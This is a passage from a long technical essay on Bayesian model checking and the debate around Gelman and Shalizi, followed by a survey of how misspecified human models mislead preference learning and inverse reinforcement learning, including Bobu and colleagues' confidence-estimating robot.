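The second example shows a real risk in choosing a statistic after searching the data for trouble. The first is less damaging, because the statistic used only four of the 50 points and the outliers had made the straight-line model predict large errors, which hid the curve. A better statistic might well have revealed it. Kruschke's larger model helped because he had already seen what was missing.

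Kruschke also suggested that looking at a graph may be Bayesian. Some psychologists model perception as inference over a huge library of possible patterns, each with a prior. On that view, an analyst who notices a curve has unconsciously given it a high posterior. He claimed only that a visual check could be fully Bayesian, not that perception definitely works this way.

Morey, Romeijn and Rouder (2013) defend a different position in *The humble Bayesian*. They contrast an overconfident Bayesian, who trusts the posterior and never checks the models, with a humble one, who updates in the usual way but treats models as representations that may or may not support conclusions about the world. They argue that if the odds favour one of two models by a million to one, it would be silly to announce that the favoured model is 99.9999% likely to be true, because only two models represent the possibilities.

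Morey and his colleagues recommend reporting odds, which don't have to add up to any fixed total. Someone can say that 0.7 is 86 billion times as probable as 0.5 without believing that either hypothesis is true. Reporting odds is more honest, but it doesn't reveal a poor fit, so the humble Bayesian still has to check the fit. They explicitly agree with Gelman and Shalizi that inventing and testing models in this way lies outside Bayesian confirmation theory. They don't regard that as a failure of the theory, since nobody expected it to invent the first model either.

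Morey and his colleagues disagree more with what Gelman and Shalizi would put in its place. Gelman and Shalizi treat a prior mainly as a device for stabilising estimates, because most statisticians don't believe their own models. But if the prior isn't a real probability, it is unclear what the posterior and the tail probability computed from it mean. Data also can't strictly falsify a model that only gives them a low probability. Psychologists often have to choose between two very different models that fit badly in different ways. Listing each model's faults doesn't settle which to prefer, so Morey and his colleagues want to keep Bayesian comparison for that choice.

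### Severe tests

Deborah Mayo, a frequentist philosopher whose idea of severe testing Gelman and Shalizi had borrowed, welcomed their paper. In her 2013 commentary, *The error-statistical philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, she asked how they could show that their checks would probably have caught an error if there had been one.

Suppose an analyst tosses a coin 100 times and rejects independence if there are 40 or fewer switches between heads and tails, which would happen with a fair, independent coin less than 4% of the time. If the coin actually repeats its last result 70% of the time, the check detects this in about 99% of cases. If it repeats 55% of the time, the check detects this in only about a fifth of cases. Passing the check is therefore good evidence against a strong tendency to repeat but hardly any evidence against a slight one, a difference that is lost if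 the analyst reports only that the model passed.

Mayo was equally strict about failures, because a small tail probability shows that something in the model is wrong, but not what. Fifty heads and 20 switches might come from a coin that repeats its last result 80% of the time. They might also come from someone alternating every ten tosses between a coin that lands heads 93% of the time and one that lands tails 93% of the time, which also gives about 20 switches on average. An analyst who sees too few switches and concludes that the coin repeats itself has not tested that explanation against the second. Mayo's own example is the Durbin–Watson test, which economists use to detect dependence between successive errors. When a model fails the test, they sometimes adopt the particular form of dependence the test is built around, although many others could have caused the failure.

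She had similar doubts about relying on graphs, because data that seem to have the wrong distribution may instead violate independence. She proposes a series of tests that check the likelihood first and then the prior. This is more demanding than anything Gelman and Shalizi describe, but it addresses a gap in their examples, where they report how well each new model fitted but say little about what other changes might have fitted equally well.

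### Theories, models and final answers

In *How to practise Bayesian statistics outside the Bayesian church*, Borsboom and Haig (2013) questioned whether a statistical model is the same as a scientific theory. Suppose a psychologist believes that men and women do not differ in intelligence, and tests a model in which their IQ scores have the same distribution. If the model fails, she can keep the theory and blame the IQ test. One researcher might test the model with Bayes' rule and another with a conventional significance test, and neither choice commits them to a particular way of judging the theory. Borsboom and Haig also argued that revising a model involves looking for an explanation of the misfit, which is neither updating nor deduction.

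Senn's commentary raised a more practical difficulty. Gelman and Shalizi reached their final model after rejecting several others, but they would report the same posterior as a Bayesian who had been certain of that model from the start and had the same prior within it. Their posterior would not reflect the serious doubts they had along the way. Senn thought this did little harm in the voting example, because the final model was richer than the first and so allowed for more uncertainty. He worried more about a simple model that happens to pass the check. In the coin example, if the coin repeated its previous result 55% of the time, the simple model would usually pass, and the analyst would then understate the uncertainty about the coin's long-run share of heads by about a tenth.

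He also noticed that model checking can break a convenient property of Bayes' rule. A statistician gets the same posterior by updating on 100 patients and then on another 100 as by updating on all 200 together. If the statistician checks the model between batches, the order can matter, because the first batch might lead to a different model. He said that checking works in practice, but asked whether it works in theory.

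In their rejoinder, Gelman and Shalizi agreed that their account of building and checking models was incomplete. They could not say in general when a discrepancy is large enough to matter, and said they were still struggling with this in their applied work. They accepted Senn's point that a model chosen for its fit doesn't have the same statistical properties as the whole procedure that chose it, but did not know how much this mattered. They also partly agreed with Morey and his colleagues, granting that an analyst who won't commit to a prior as a probability gives up some opportunities to refute it. But they still considered the posterior probabilities of whole models too sensitive to arbitrary choices to be useful.

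### Is checking a rough form of updating?

Some defenders of Bayesian reasoning accept everything Gelman and Shalizi say about practice but still hold that model checking is Bayesian. They argue that an ideal reasoner would have a prior over every hypothesis and update on all the evidence. Nobody can do this, so people use graphs and simulations, which work to the extent that they approximate the ideal calculation. On this view, an analyst who abandons a model because it fits terribly is in effect judging that there must be a better model with a much higher posterior.

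This explains why analysts check some statistics and not others, which an account based only on tail probabilities leaves out. Every sequence of 100 tosses is extreme by some measure if the measure can be chosen afterwards. Analysts count switches because streaky coins are fairly plausible, and they don't count heads on prime-numbered tosses because hardly anything would affect those tosses in particular. Their choice of statistic reflects a rough judgement about which alternatives deserve attention, much as a prior would.

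But the ideal gives the analyst little guidance on which statistic to choose, how many simulations to run or when to stop. In most real cases, the analyst also can't test whether a check approximates the ideal answer, because that would require the calculation that nobody can perform.

A reader put a version of this argument to Gelman in the comments on *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics (with all the discussions!)*. Gelman allowed that it might be fruitful to view checking as approximate Bayesian inference, but said he wasn't doing that, because he assigns no probabilities to the alternatives. He gave a technical reason for not assigning them, which is that an arbitrary choice of prior can determine which model is favored even when it hardly affects the estimates within a model. For example, if the data determine a parameter very precisely, changing the standard deviation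 of its prior from 100 to 1,000 hardly moves the estimate. But the new prior spreads its probability over a range ten times as wide, so the model's average likelihood falls by a factor of about ten, and so do its odds against any other model. Three such parameters would change the odds by a factor of about a thousand.

Later exchanges have mostly refined these positions. In *Discussion with Sander Greenland on posterior predictive checks* (2014), Gelman again distinguishes checking a model from testing a hypothesis in order to reject it. Greenland, an epidemiologist, disagreed with him about the value of posterior predictive checks.

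Mayo returned to the subject in *Gelman at the PSA*, her notes on a 2016 symposium where Gelman defended what he called falsificationist Bayesianism. Gelman was not troubled by the objection that posterior predictive checks use the data twice. He said that a check with little power tests a feature that the model fits almost automatically. That is a reasonable answer for someone exploring a model's faults, but it doesn't help anyone who has taken a pass as reassurance. Mayo replied that even a real discrepancy is only the first step. Large randomised trials of hormone replacement therapy in 2002 found a statistically significant increase in heart disease. This finding was grounds for rejecting the hypothesis of no effect and, with a further argument, the widely accepted claim that the therapy protected the heart.

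Gelman (2024), in *Analogy between (a) model checking in Bayesian statistics…*, argues that it is good that Bayesian inference can give ridiculous answers, because they show that the model needs fixing. He prefers obvious failures to hidden ones. With the streaky coin, the failure is hidden, because a posterior of 99.7% for a fair coin after 50 heads looks sensible to anyone who hasn't seen the order of the tosses.

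### What the dispute changes in practice

Much of this disagreement is about the word "Bayesian". Gelman, Shalizi and Kruschke would all look at the graph, notice the curve, add a term to the model and estimate it by Bayes' rule, and their finished analyses would be indistinguishable.

Their approaches would differ if no better model came to mind. Gelman and Shalizi could still report that the straight line fails and how, while Kruschke's method would have nothing further to estimate. If two models both fit badly and someone had to choose between them, Morey and his colleagues would compute a Bayes factor, while Gelman and Shalizi would probably try to build a larger model that includes both. They suggest doing this for two theories of how people choose a political party, one that voters want the party closest to them and the other that they want a party that leans firmly their way.

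Mayo and Senn ask for two steps that many analysts, Bayesian or not, skip. Before trusting a model that passed a check, an analyst should simulate data with the faults that would matter and measure how often the check detects them. Before reporting an uncertainty, she should consider how it would have changed if the checks had led her to another model. Both steps take time, but she can do them without deciding whether model checking is Bayesian.

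The question matters more when no analyst is present. In their rejoinder, Gelman and Shalizi imagined programming an artificial intelligence to do Bayesian data analysis. They thought inference would be straightforward for many models, and they could just about imagine the program building larger models from standard parts. They were less sure how it would carry out a predictive check without a "homunculus", a little person inside who looks at the simulations and sees that something is wrong. Language models can now do part of this job by proposing test statistics. A program that only updates has no such check, and will keep computing posteriors over its original list of hypotheses unless its designers give it another way to respond to a bad fit.

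## How wrong models of people mislead preference learning

A program that learns preferences infers what a person wants from what she does, using an assumed link between the two. An error in that link becomes an error about her preferences. Anyone can check a program's predictions of coin tosses by comparing them with the tosses, but there may be nothing to compare with its answer about what she wants, because nobody can observe that.

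Steinhardt and Evans (2017), in *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of someone who travels from home to a café that has already closed. A program that assumes she knew it was closed can't explain the trip by a wish for a drink, so it infers that she wanted something else, such as a walk. The false assumption about what she knew leads to a wrong conclusion about what she wanted, even though the program recorded her movements correctly and made no arithmetic mistakes.

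### Three places for the error

A program that uses the Boltzmann choice rule needs a list of possible reward functions, a formula that turns rewards into choice probabilities, and a set of options to sum over in the formula's denominator. Any one of these can be wrong even if the other two are right.

The robot arm described earlier had an incomplete list of reward functions, since none included distance from people. In the café example, "She wants a drink" was probably already on the program's list, but the program rejected it because it assumed that she knew all her options when she chose, so a longer list would not have helped.

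### Options the person never had

If a program's model of someone includes an option she didn't have, the program may infer that she strongly prefers not to take it. In other cases, the person made no choice at all. Steinhardt and Evans imagine a film of two pilots in which someone attacks one of them and he hits back by reflex. Whether the blow reveals anything about his values depends on what went on in his mind, which the film doesn't show. A program that labels every movement as an action will treat the blow as evidence of his values regardless.

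Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020) give a more ordinary example in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*. A shop sells a cheap packet of peanuts in dull packaging and an expensive packet, with fewer peanuts, in flashy packaging. A shopper notices only the flashy packet and buys it. If a robot assumes she compared both packets, it infers that she likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

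Suppose the robot starts out thinking it equally likely that she prefers the cheap packet by 2 units of reward or the flashy one by 2 units. With β at 1, each purchase of the flashy packet multiplies the odds that she prefers it by e², or about 7.4. After five such purchases, the odds are about 22,000 to 1. Yet the purchases contain no information about her preference, because someone who sees only one packet buys it whatever she prefers. A predictive check wouldn't reveal the problem, because the favoured hypothesis gives five flashy purchases in a row a probability of 53%.

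Freedman and colleagues measured how much harm such errors do in simulations of people and robots on four 20-by-20 grids. Some squares contained lava, and one was the goal. The robot was given the simulated person's reward for reaching the goal, and had to infer her penalties for lava and for each extra step from one demonstrated route. She always demonstrated the best route among her options. The robot computed one posterior using her real options and another using a wrong set of options, then planned a route from each. The loss is how much worse the second route was under her true reward function.

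The table shows the average loss over 24 trials for each kind of error. "Best route" means the best one in either the robot's set or the person's.

| Options the robot assumed | Best route open to the person? | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Too few | Yes | 0.04 |
| Too many | Yes | −0.04 |
| Some missing, some extra | Yes | −0.001 |
| Too many | No | 0.228 |
| Some missing, some extra | No | 2.059 |

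The median loss was zero in every row, so the robot often planned an equally good route despite the error. The high average in the last row comes from a few large losses, the worst of them 24.7. In one example of how this happens, the person has only two routes, both poor, and picks the one that crosses slightly less lava. Every alternative in the robot's set is shorter and crosses less lava than the route she picked, so the robot concludes that she likes lava and long routes, when in fact she dislikes both.

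The first two rows cancel because swapping the person's set with the robot's turns a harmful error into a helpful one of the same size, provided she would choose the same route from either set. The average loss is therefore zero when both versions are equally likely. Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers should lean towards assuming too many options, which makes the disastrous combination less likely.

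That advice would not have helped the peanut shopper's robot, which had assumed one option too many. It also fails in the one test with a realistic bias. The simulated person considered only routes that end at the goal, because people tend to take "goal" to mean "the place to finish". The robot assumed she had considered and rejected a route that avoided the lava and never reached the goal, and the resulting loss was 0.666. The other trials used randomly chosen sets of options, so their averages are little evidence of how often real people's blind spots do serious harm.

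The robot can easily detect an error when the person does something outside its set of possible choices. Freedman and colleagues say it should then fall back on some safe behaviour. The flashy peanuts were in the robot's set, so it detected no error.

### Choice rules that people don't follow

The Boltzmann rule allows for random mistakes, but many human mistakes are systematic. Steinhardt and Evans simulate a program that watches Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task such as writing a paper, and infers how much she values finishing it. Working reduces her reward by 1 unit. A fully rational Alice would do the task on the first day or never, since waiting gains her nothing. The simulated Alice waits until the last possible day.

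After Alice has put off a task for six days, a program that assumes she is noisily rational assigns a very high probability to her valuing the finished task less than the effort it takes. When she finally does it, the program attributes most of her record to noise, and its estimate returns to about where it started. A second program also allows for hyperbolic discounting, in which people give the present so much extra weight that they keep postponing what they mean to do. It never assigns a high probability to Alice not caring about the task.

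People may also still be finding out what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a service that recommends films to someone who is trying out genres. It defines the viewer's regret as the total reward she has missed by not always choosing the best option. In one of the paper's models, the only assumption about her is that her average regret per choice shrinks towards zero.

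A program can then learn which option is best by assuming that it is whatever she chose last. But no method can be sure of recovering the reward function. A viewer who settles on thrillers, for example, stops giving evidence about whether she prefers comedies to horror films. In another model, her estimates of the rewards approach the truth and she keeps choosing by the Boltzmann rule. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a program can then recover the rewards from how often she makes each choice, because her occasional inferior choices reveal how much she values each option. This works only if her mistakes really follow the Boltzmann rule.

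Comparisons raise a similar problem. Suppose people watch two short clips of a taxi, one in which it drives towards its destination and one in which it drives in circles. It uses the same amount of fuel in both and doesn't arrive in either. Under a common rule, people prefer the clip with the larger sum of rewards, so their choices should split evenly here. Most people would surely choose the clip in which the taxi is getting closer to its destination. A program that uses the rule to learn from their choices has to infer that they like the stretch of road in that clip.

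An alternative rule is that people compare regret, meaning how far each taxi fell short of the best it could have done. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) cites a 2022 study by Knox and colleagues in which differences in regret predicted people's preferences better than differences in summed reward. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) extends this idea to the intermediate steps of a language model's reasoning, arguing that people who judge a step compare it with the best alternative as well as looking at its result. Researchers can test rules like these, and the Bradley–Terry model, on preference data.

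### Right about behaviour, wrong about wants

A wrong account of what someone wants can predict her actions very well. Steinhardt and Evans imagine a person who does a boring task for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. A program that infers she enjoys boring tasks will predict her actions correctly 99% of the time.

A wrong hypothesis can even beat one that correctly identifies the goal. Suppose the "enjoys boring tasks" hypothesis gives each day a 99% probability of being boring. The "has a goal" hypothesis is right about the goal but vague about when she takes days off, so it gives only a 90% probability to what she does on each of the 100 days. Bayes' rule then favours "enjoys boring tasks" by about 139 to 1. A helpful robot that relied on this result would look for more boring tasks to give her.

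An account closer to the underlying mechanism doesn't always predict better, so examining behaviour in more detail may not favour the true model. Steinhardt and Evans think it reasonable to expect that it would, since someone who studies for an exam chooses what to read and when to stop in ways that make sense only if there is an exam. But they give a counterexample from language research. Linguistic theory describes sentences as trees, yet at the time they wrote, the models that best predicted the next word treated text more or less as a chain.

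The available data make this harder, because internet companies have brief records of many people, while plans unfold over months in one person's life. Even when a company follows someone for years, it mostly sees what she does online. It may record every evening she spent reading course notes but miss the exam, the pass and the internship that followed. Steinhardt and Evans suggest concentrating on the predictions most closely tied to what the person wants, such as the prediction for day 100. But someone has to know which predictions those are, just as an analyst has to know which test statistic to compute.

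### When a wrong choice rule does no harm

Every choice rule is somewhat wrong, so it matters how much error a program can tolerate. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked this out for environments with finitely many states and actions. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. A behavioural model turns a reward function into a policy. Write R for the person's true reward function, g for the behavioural model that actually describes her, and f for the one the program assumes. With unlimited data, the program settles on some reward function R′ for which

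f(R′) = g(R)

If f and g are the same, R′ may still differ from R, but only in harmless ways. Skalse and Abate proved that two reward functions rank all policies in the same order exactly when one can turn into the other through a combination of these changes:

- multiplying every reward by the same positive number;
- potential shaping, which gives each state a number Φ and adds γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward for each step, where the discount factor γ is the weight of a reward one step away relative to the same reward now;
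- moving reward between the possible results of an action while keeping the average the same, so that a coin toss for 10 or 0 becomes a certain 5.

Now suppose f is the Boltzmann model and g is something else. If the program only needs to find the best policy, it can still succeed as long as the person takes every action some of the time and the best action in each state more often than any inferior one. Her mistakes can otherwise follow any pattern.

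Suppose someone likes tea best, then coffee, then water, but the water is nearest. She takes tea 50% of the time, water 30% and coffee 20%. The Boltzmann model correctly puts tea first but wrongly ranks water above coffee. A robot that used this ranking would correctly bring her tea, but if the tea ran out, it would bring water when she would prefer coffee. Alice's case is worse, because the option she chooses most often, waiting, isn't the best one for her.

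If the program needs the whole ranking, it can tolerate an error only in β. Skalse and Abate show that a wrong β only rescales the rewards. Their theorem assumes unlimited data, so the earlier warning against setting β too high still holds when data are limited. If the program instead uses the older assumption that people always act optimally, it can tolerate no error at all.

### When a small error does great harm

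The 2023 paper also proved that to be sure of finding the best policy, a program must have exactly the right discount factor and exactly the right model of how actions lead to results. Skalse and Abate presumed at the time that a slightly wrong value would produce a similar reward function. Their 2024 paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, showed that it might not.

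Skalse and Abate measure how wrong a reward function is with a distance that is 0 when two reward functions rank all policies alike and 1 when one ranks them in the reverse order of the other. They first remove differences that don't affect the ranking, because the ordinary distance between two lists of numbers, which Hong and colleagues used in 2022, is misleading here. Multiplying every reward by a thousand changes the list enormously but leaves the ranking the same, while a reward function with tiny values is very close to its exact opposite, which reverses the ranking.

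They proved that for any two different discount factors, however close, there are cases in which the inferred reward function is at least 0.5 away from the true one. For example, suppose a reward function gives a reward of 990 for arriving home and a penalty of 1,000 for leaving. Someone with a discount factor of 0.99 who arrives now and leaves on the next step discounts the penalty to 990, which cancels the reward. A program that assumes 0.99 therefore can't distinguish this reward function from one that gives no reward or penalty for either. But if the person's discount factor is really 0.98, she discounts the penalty to only 980. Each such visit is then worth a net 10 to her, which would outweigh her other rewards if those were around 1.

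Economists' estimates of how people discount the future vary widely, so an error of 0.01 is modest. But a program would need some reason to choose such a peculiar reward function over the simple one. Skalse and Abate accept that limiting the set of reward functions might avoid some of their results. It is hard, though, to make sure the set still includes the true reward function, so the problem of an incomplete list returns.

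Another of their theorems concerns small errors in the observed behaviour, such as those caused by too few observations. For any behavioural model in which behaviour changes smoothly with reward, including the Boltzmann model, two people can behave almost identically and have almost opposite preferences. If A is worth 10.001 to someone and B is worth 10, then with β at 1 she chooses A 50.025% of the time. Someone for whom the two values are swapped chooses A 49.975% of the time. Their preferences are opposite, but it would take millions of choices to notice the difference.

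This person hardly cares, so getting her preferences wrong seems to matter very little. But someone who cares a great deal and chooses carelessly can also make near-even choices. The distance measure ignores how strongly people care, and Skalse and Abate say other measures might support weaker guarantees. The theorems describe the worst case, and don't show how often programs go badly wrong with real people. Skalse and Abate conclude that inverse reinforcement learning needs caution, careful inspection of the reward functions it produces, and data besides behaviour.

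### Opposite preferences, identical behaviour

So far the programs have had a fixed choice rule. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that a program that tries to learn the rule along with the reward can't determine both from behaviour alone.

They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which stands for everything that turns her wants into actions, including her biases. Her policy is p(R). For any planner p, define an opposite planner −p, which does with a reward function whatever p would do with its negative. Then

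(−p)(−R) = p(R)

A chess player who wants to win and chooses good moves plays exactly the same games as one who wants to lose but always chooses the move that best avoids losing. Each possible game has the same probability under both descriptions, so the Bayes factor between them is always 1 and the posterior odds stay equal to the prior odds. A posterior predictive check would simulate the same games from both, whatever test statistic the analyst chose. Watching the player in new situations doesn't help, because the two descriptions agree in every situation.

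Any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, given a suitable planner. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that preferring simple explanations doesn't solve this problem. They measure simplicity by program length, as in Solomonoff's universal prior. A program that picks the action with the lowest score is about as short as one that picks the highest, so the explanation that people choose what they like least is about as simple as the explanation that they choose what they like most.

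Some absurd explanations are simpler still, such as that the person wants nothing and just happens to behave as she does, or that she wants to do exactly what she does at each moment, for its own sake. These need little more than a description of her behaviour. A realistic explanation also has to include how strong each of her biases is. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that this requires a good deal of extra information, and they support the conjecture by pointing out how much people disagree about what is rational. The results also assume a reasonable programming language, since a contrived one could make any explanation short.

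### Assumptions that could separate them

People judge what others want, and often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they didn't learn from observation alone. They call these assumptions normative because they concern what counts as approximately rational behaviour and which wants are likely.

The Boltzmann rule already contains an assumption about how people's choices relate to what they want, because it requires β to be zero or more. A person with a β of −1 and the opposite rewards would make exactly the same choices as a person with a β of 1. Designers exclude negative values because they believe that people tend to get what they want more often than chance would allow. This very modest assumption rules out the perverse chess player, who consistently chooses against their own goals, but it doesn't settle whether a smoker who keeps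 lighting up wants to smoke or wants to stop and can't.

A stronger approach is to watch people in tasks where the reward is already known, such as a game played for money, and learn what mistakes they make. A program could then allow for the same mistakes elsewhere. This assumes that the players want the money and that they make similar mistakes in other parts of life.

Looking at how a person reaches a decision may also help us infer what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob with a very strong hand, which only one unlikely pair of cards could beat. Bob bets confidently and Alice calls, meaning that she matches his bet and the players show their cards. Perhaps she wants money and has worked out that she will probably win. Or perhaps she wants to seduce Bob by letting him win a large sum, and thinks from his manner that he has the better hand. We could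 tell which if we could read the procedure in her head and see whether it works out the odds from the cards or gauges Bob's confidence. But somebody would have to work out what the parts of that procedure mean, because the brain doesn't label them.

### Milder errors leave traces

Unlike the two chess players, the two explanations of Alice's call would predict different behavior if Alice could see Bob's cards. Most of the errors in this section could likewise be revealed by observing the person in a different situation. The woman who wanted a drink will look for another café, and the shopper will change packets if someone puts the cheap peanuts at eye level. A robot can also watch for corrections that none of its hypotheses explains well.

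Alice's procrastination is also detectable, given enough examples of it. If she were merely erratic, with the same chance of starting work on each of the nine days, she would finish on exactly the ninth day at most 4.3% of the time, whatever that chance was. The probability of her doing so on ten tasks in a row would be less than 1 in 10 trillion. A check that counted last-day finishes would therefore reject the noisy-rationality model decisively.

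Such a check still wouldn't show what Alice wants. Either hyperbolic discounting or a liking for the thrill of a deadline would explain the pattern. She might be grateful for a push to start earlier in the first case, but she would resent it in the second. Observing more of her behaviour could help, for example if she asked her editor to set an earlier deadline. But a program can count that request in favour of the push only if it assumes that what she asks for in advance reflects her wishes better than what she does on the day.

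## A robot that estimates whether it can explain a person's correction

The person in the earlier example pushed the arm away from her body, which lowered the cup as a side effect. Someone who only wanted the cup lower would have pushed straight down. A robot that noticed the difference could have concluded that none of its hypotheses explained the push well. In 2018, Bobu and colleagues built a robot that does this for corrections, and in 2020 they extended the method to full demonstrations.

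Most preference learning methods treat β, the reliability parameter in the Boltzmann rule, as a constant, but this robot estimates it from what the person does. If the estimate is low for every objective on the list, the robot learns little or nothing from that input.

### The origin in pedestrian prediction

The idea came from research on predicting where people will walk. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) describes a small quadcopter that has to cross a room without hitting someone walking there. The quadcopter assumes that the person is heading for a known place by the most direct route, and uses the Boltzmann rule to allow for departures from that route. It predicts an almost straight line when β is high, while a low β spreads its predictions out in all directions, so that it has to leave the person more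 room. It only accepts flight paths with an estimated collision probability of 1% or less.

People usually interpret β as a measure of how rational someone is, but Fisac and colleagues interpreted it as the robot's confidence in its own model. If the person walks around a coffee spill that is missing from the quadcopter's model, her sensible detour looks like a poor choice under that model. A lower β makes the quadcopter more cautious whatever the reason for her detour.

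The quadcopter keeps a probability for each of about ten values of β and updates them as she moves. Between observations, it moves the probabilities closer to equal, so older steps count for less and its confidence can recover. If she might be going to any of several places, it updates joint probabilities for β and her destination.

Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them to a simulated quadcopter, comparing the estimated β with fixed values of 0.05 and 10. When people walked straight to a known goal, all three versions did about equally well. The model was wrong in the other two situations. When people walked around the spill, the version that estimated β was generally safer, keeping further from them than the other two, and it arrived sooner. When people walked to a place the quadcopter didn't know about, estimating β saved several seconds but made no clear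 difference to how close the quadcopter came to them.

*Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (Lu, Bui and colleagues, 2026) makes the method much faster by simulating many possible walks in parallel on a graphics processor. Each simulated walk uses a goal and a value of β drawn from the robot's current belief. The system makes predictions 125 times a second, and a real robot used them to move among several people. Lu and colleagues say that β can be read either as the person's rationality or as confidence in the model of her behaviour, and faster computation doesn't show which of these explains a low value.

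### A joint belief over objectives and β

β is harder to use in preference learning than in predicting where a person will walk, because a robot can check a predicted walk a second later but has no such check for an objective it infers.

In the method of Bobu and colleagues, an objective is again a set of feature weights, called θ, and the cost of a movement is the weighted sum of its features. The robot keeps a probability b(θ, β) for every combination of an objective and a value of β. After each input from the person, it applies Bayes' rule:

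new b(θ, β) = P(input | θ, β) × b(θ, β) / ( sum of the same product over all combinations )

The likelihood follows the Boltzmann rule, with exp(−β × cost) in place of exp(β × reward). Situational confidence is the robot's inferred value of β, interpreted as a measure of how well its hypotheses explain the input.

For demonstrations, the robot considered three features: how efficient the movement was, how close the cup stayed to the table, and how far it stayed from a laptop. It had 19 sets of weights and nine values of β from 0.01 to 100, giving 171 combinations. The denominator of the Boltzmann rule should include every movement the arm could make. The researchers approximated it with 1,500 sample movements, each computed to suit a random set of weights. They say this works well in practice but has no theoretical justification.

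If β is low for every objective, designers can have the robot ask the person what she meant or ignore the input. They can also let the robot plan with its updated belief. This needs no special rule, because an input with a β near zero hardly changes the robot's belief about the objective.

### Why the objectives must have the same length

Because β only multiplies the cost, a weight of 1 on the cup's distance from the table with β at 10 gives exactly the same choice probabilities as a weight of 10 with β at 1. If the list included both objectives, the same push would lead to a β ten times as high for the first as for the second, though both explain the push equally well.

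Bobu and colleagues remove this ambiguity by requiring every θ to have length 1, so the squares of its weights add up to 1. The robot can then compare β across objectives.

β still has no universal scale. If the robot measured the distance to the table in centimetres instead of metres, the β that fits an objective based only on that distance would be 100 times smaller. The 2020 paper therefore relies on relative values, and suggests using a few simulated demonstrations to decide how low β must be before the robot raises an alarm.

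### Twenty identical choices

A small example shows what estimating β does and does not achieve. Suppose a robot offers someone three ways of carrying a cup (A, B and D). It considers two objectives, keeping the cup close to the table (T) and keeping it away from the laptop (L). The costs are as follows.

| Option | Cost under T | Cost under L |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 3 |
| B | 3 | 0 |
| D | 2 | 2.2 |

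The person chooses D 20 times out of 20. With β fixed at 1, D has a probability of 11.4% under T and 9.5% under L. Each choice of D therefore multiplies the odds in favour of T by about 1.2, and after 20 choices they are about 36 to 1. The robot is 97% sure that she wants the cup close to the table. But under T she should have chosen A about 84% of the time, and she never chose it.

Suppose β may be either 0 or 1, and the robot starts with equal probabilities for all four combinations of objective and β. At β = 0, each option has a probability of one third, so 20 D's in a row are about 4 billion times as probable as at β = 1. After seeing them, the robot assigns nearly all its probability to β = 0. T and L make identical predictions at β = 0, so the odds between them return to even. This is an improvement, because the robot no longer believes it has learned what she wants.

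The enlarged model still describes her badly. At β = 0, we should expect six or seven D's in 20 choices, and the probability of getting 20 is about 3 in 10 billion. Adding more values of β wouldn't help, because D is most probable at β = 0 under both objectives. A posterior predictive check that counted the D's would reject this model too.

Someone who doesn't care might choose A seven times, B seven times and D six times, and the odds in favour of β = 0 would be about 2.5 million to 1. The robot is practically certain that β is 0 for both people, but the first, who chose D all 20 times, is perfectly consistent and presumably has a reason that isn't on the robot's list. The number of D's distinguishes them, because someone choosing at random could easily choose D six times but would almost never choose it 20 times.

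### A shortcut for live corrections

A robot can analyse a demonstration after it ends, but it has to respond to a push while still moving. Updating the full joint belief would take too long, so Bobu and colleagues estimate β first, without considering any particular objective.

They assume that the person decides how the features should change and then tries to get that change with as little effort as possible. The robot measures her push, u, and works out how it would change the features. It then searches for u*, the gentlest push that would have changed them in the same way. The estimate is

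β̂ = k / ( 2λ × ( |u|² − |u*|² ) )

Here k is the number of dimensions in which she can push, which is seven for an arm with seven joints, λ is the weight on effort, and |u|² is the squared size of the push. The objective doesn't appear because any two pushes that produce the same features have the same value under it, apart from the effort.

Suppose λ is 1 and the person pushes down with a squared size of 10. If the gentlest push that lowers the cup equally far has a squared size of 9, β̂ is 3.5. Now suppose she pushes just as hard but mostly sideways, and the cup drops only slightly. A push with a squared size of 2 might have lowered it that far, which would make β̂ about 0.44. She used far more effort than lowering the cup required, so she probably wanted something else.

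The formula also gives a lower β̂ for harder pushes. If she pushes twice as hard in the same direction and this doubles the effect on every feature, the wasted effort quadruples and β̂ falls to a quarter. A forceful person could therefore seem harder to explain than a gentle one who wants the same thing.

The robot next has to decide what β̂ implies. The researchers collected pushes whose purpose they knew, and labelled each one explained or unexplained according to whether its purpose was among the robot's features. They fitted a curve to the values of β̂ in each group. When a new push arrives, the robot uses the two curves and Bayes' rule to find the probability that the push belongs to the explained group. It then updates its weights:

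new θ = old θ − α × w × ( features after the push − features of the planned movement )

The number α sets the step size. The number w lies between 0 and 1, and is higher when the push is more likely to be one the robot can explain. For example, suppose α is 0.01 and a push reduces the feature for distance from the table by 10 units. The weight on that distance rises by 0.1 if w is 1, and by 0.01 if w is 0.1. If w is 0, the robot learns nothing from the push. Earlier methods in effect always set w to 1.

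To compute w, the robot also needs a model of what an unexplained push would do to the features. Bobu and colleagues assume the resulting features follow a bell curve around the planned ones, and a designer has to choose the curve's width. The 2020 paper shows that if the curve is extremely wide or extremely narrow, w approaches 1 and the robot learns from every push, as the older methods did. The researchers set the width using their labelled pushes and had no automatic way to do so.

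### Demonstrations from 12 people

Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to guide a real robot arm by hand as it carried a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. In the first test, participants tried to keep the cup away from the laptop, which was one of the robot's three features. Ten of the 12 demonstrations gave a high β for the right objective. The other two passed too close to the laptop. When the robot combined all 12, the most probable β was about 1, compared with 100 for one good demonstration, but the robot was more certain of the objective.

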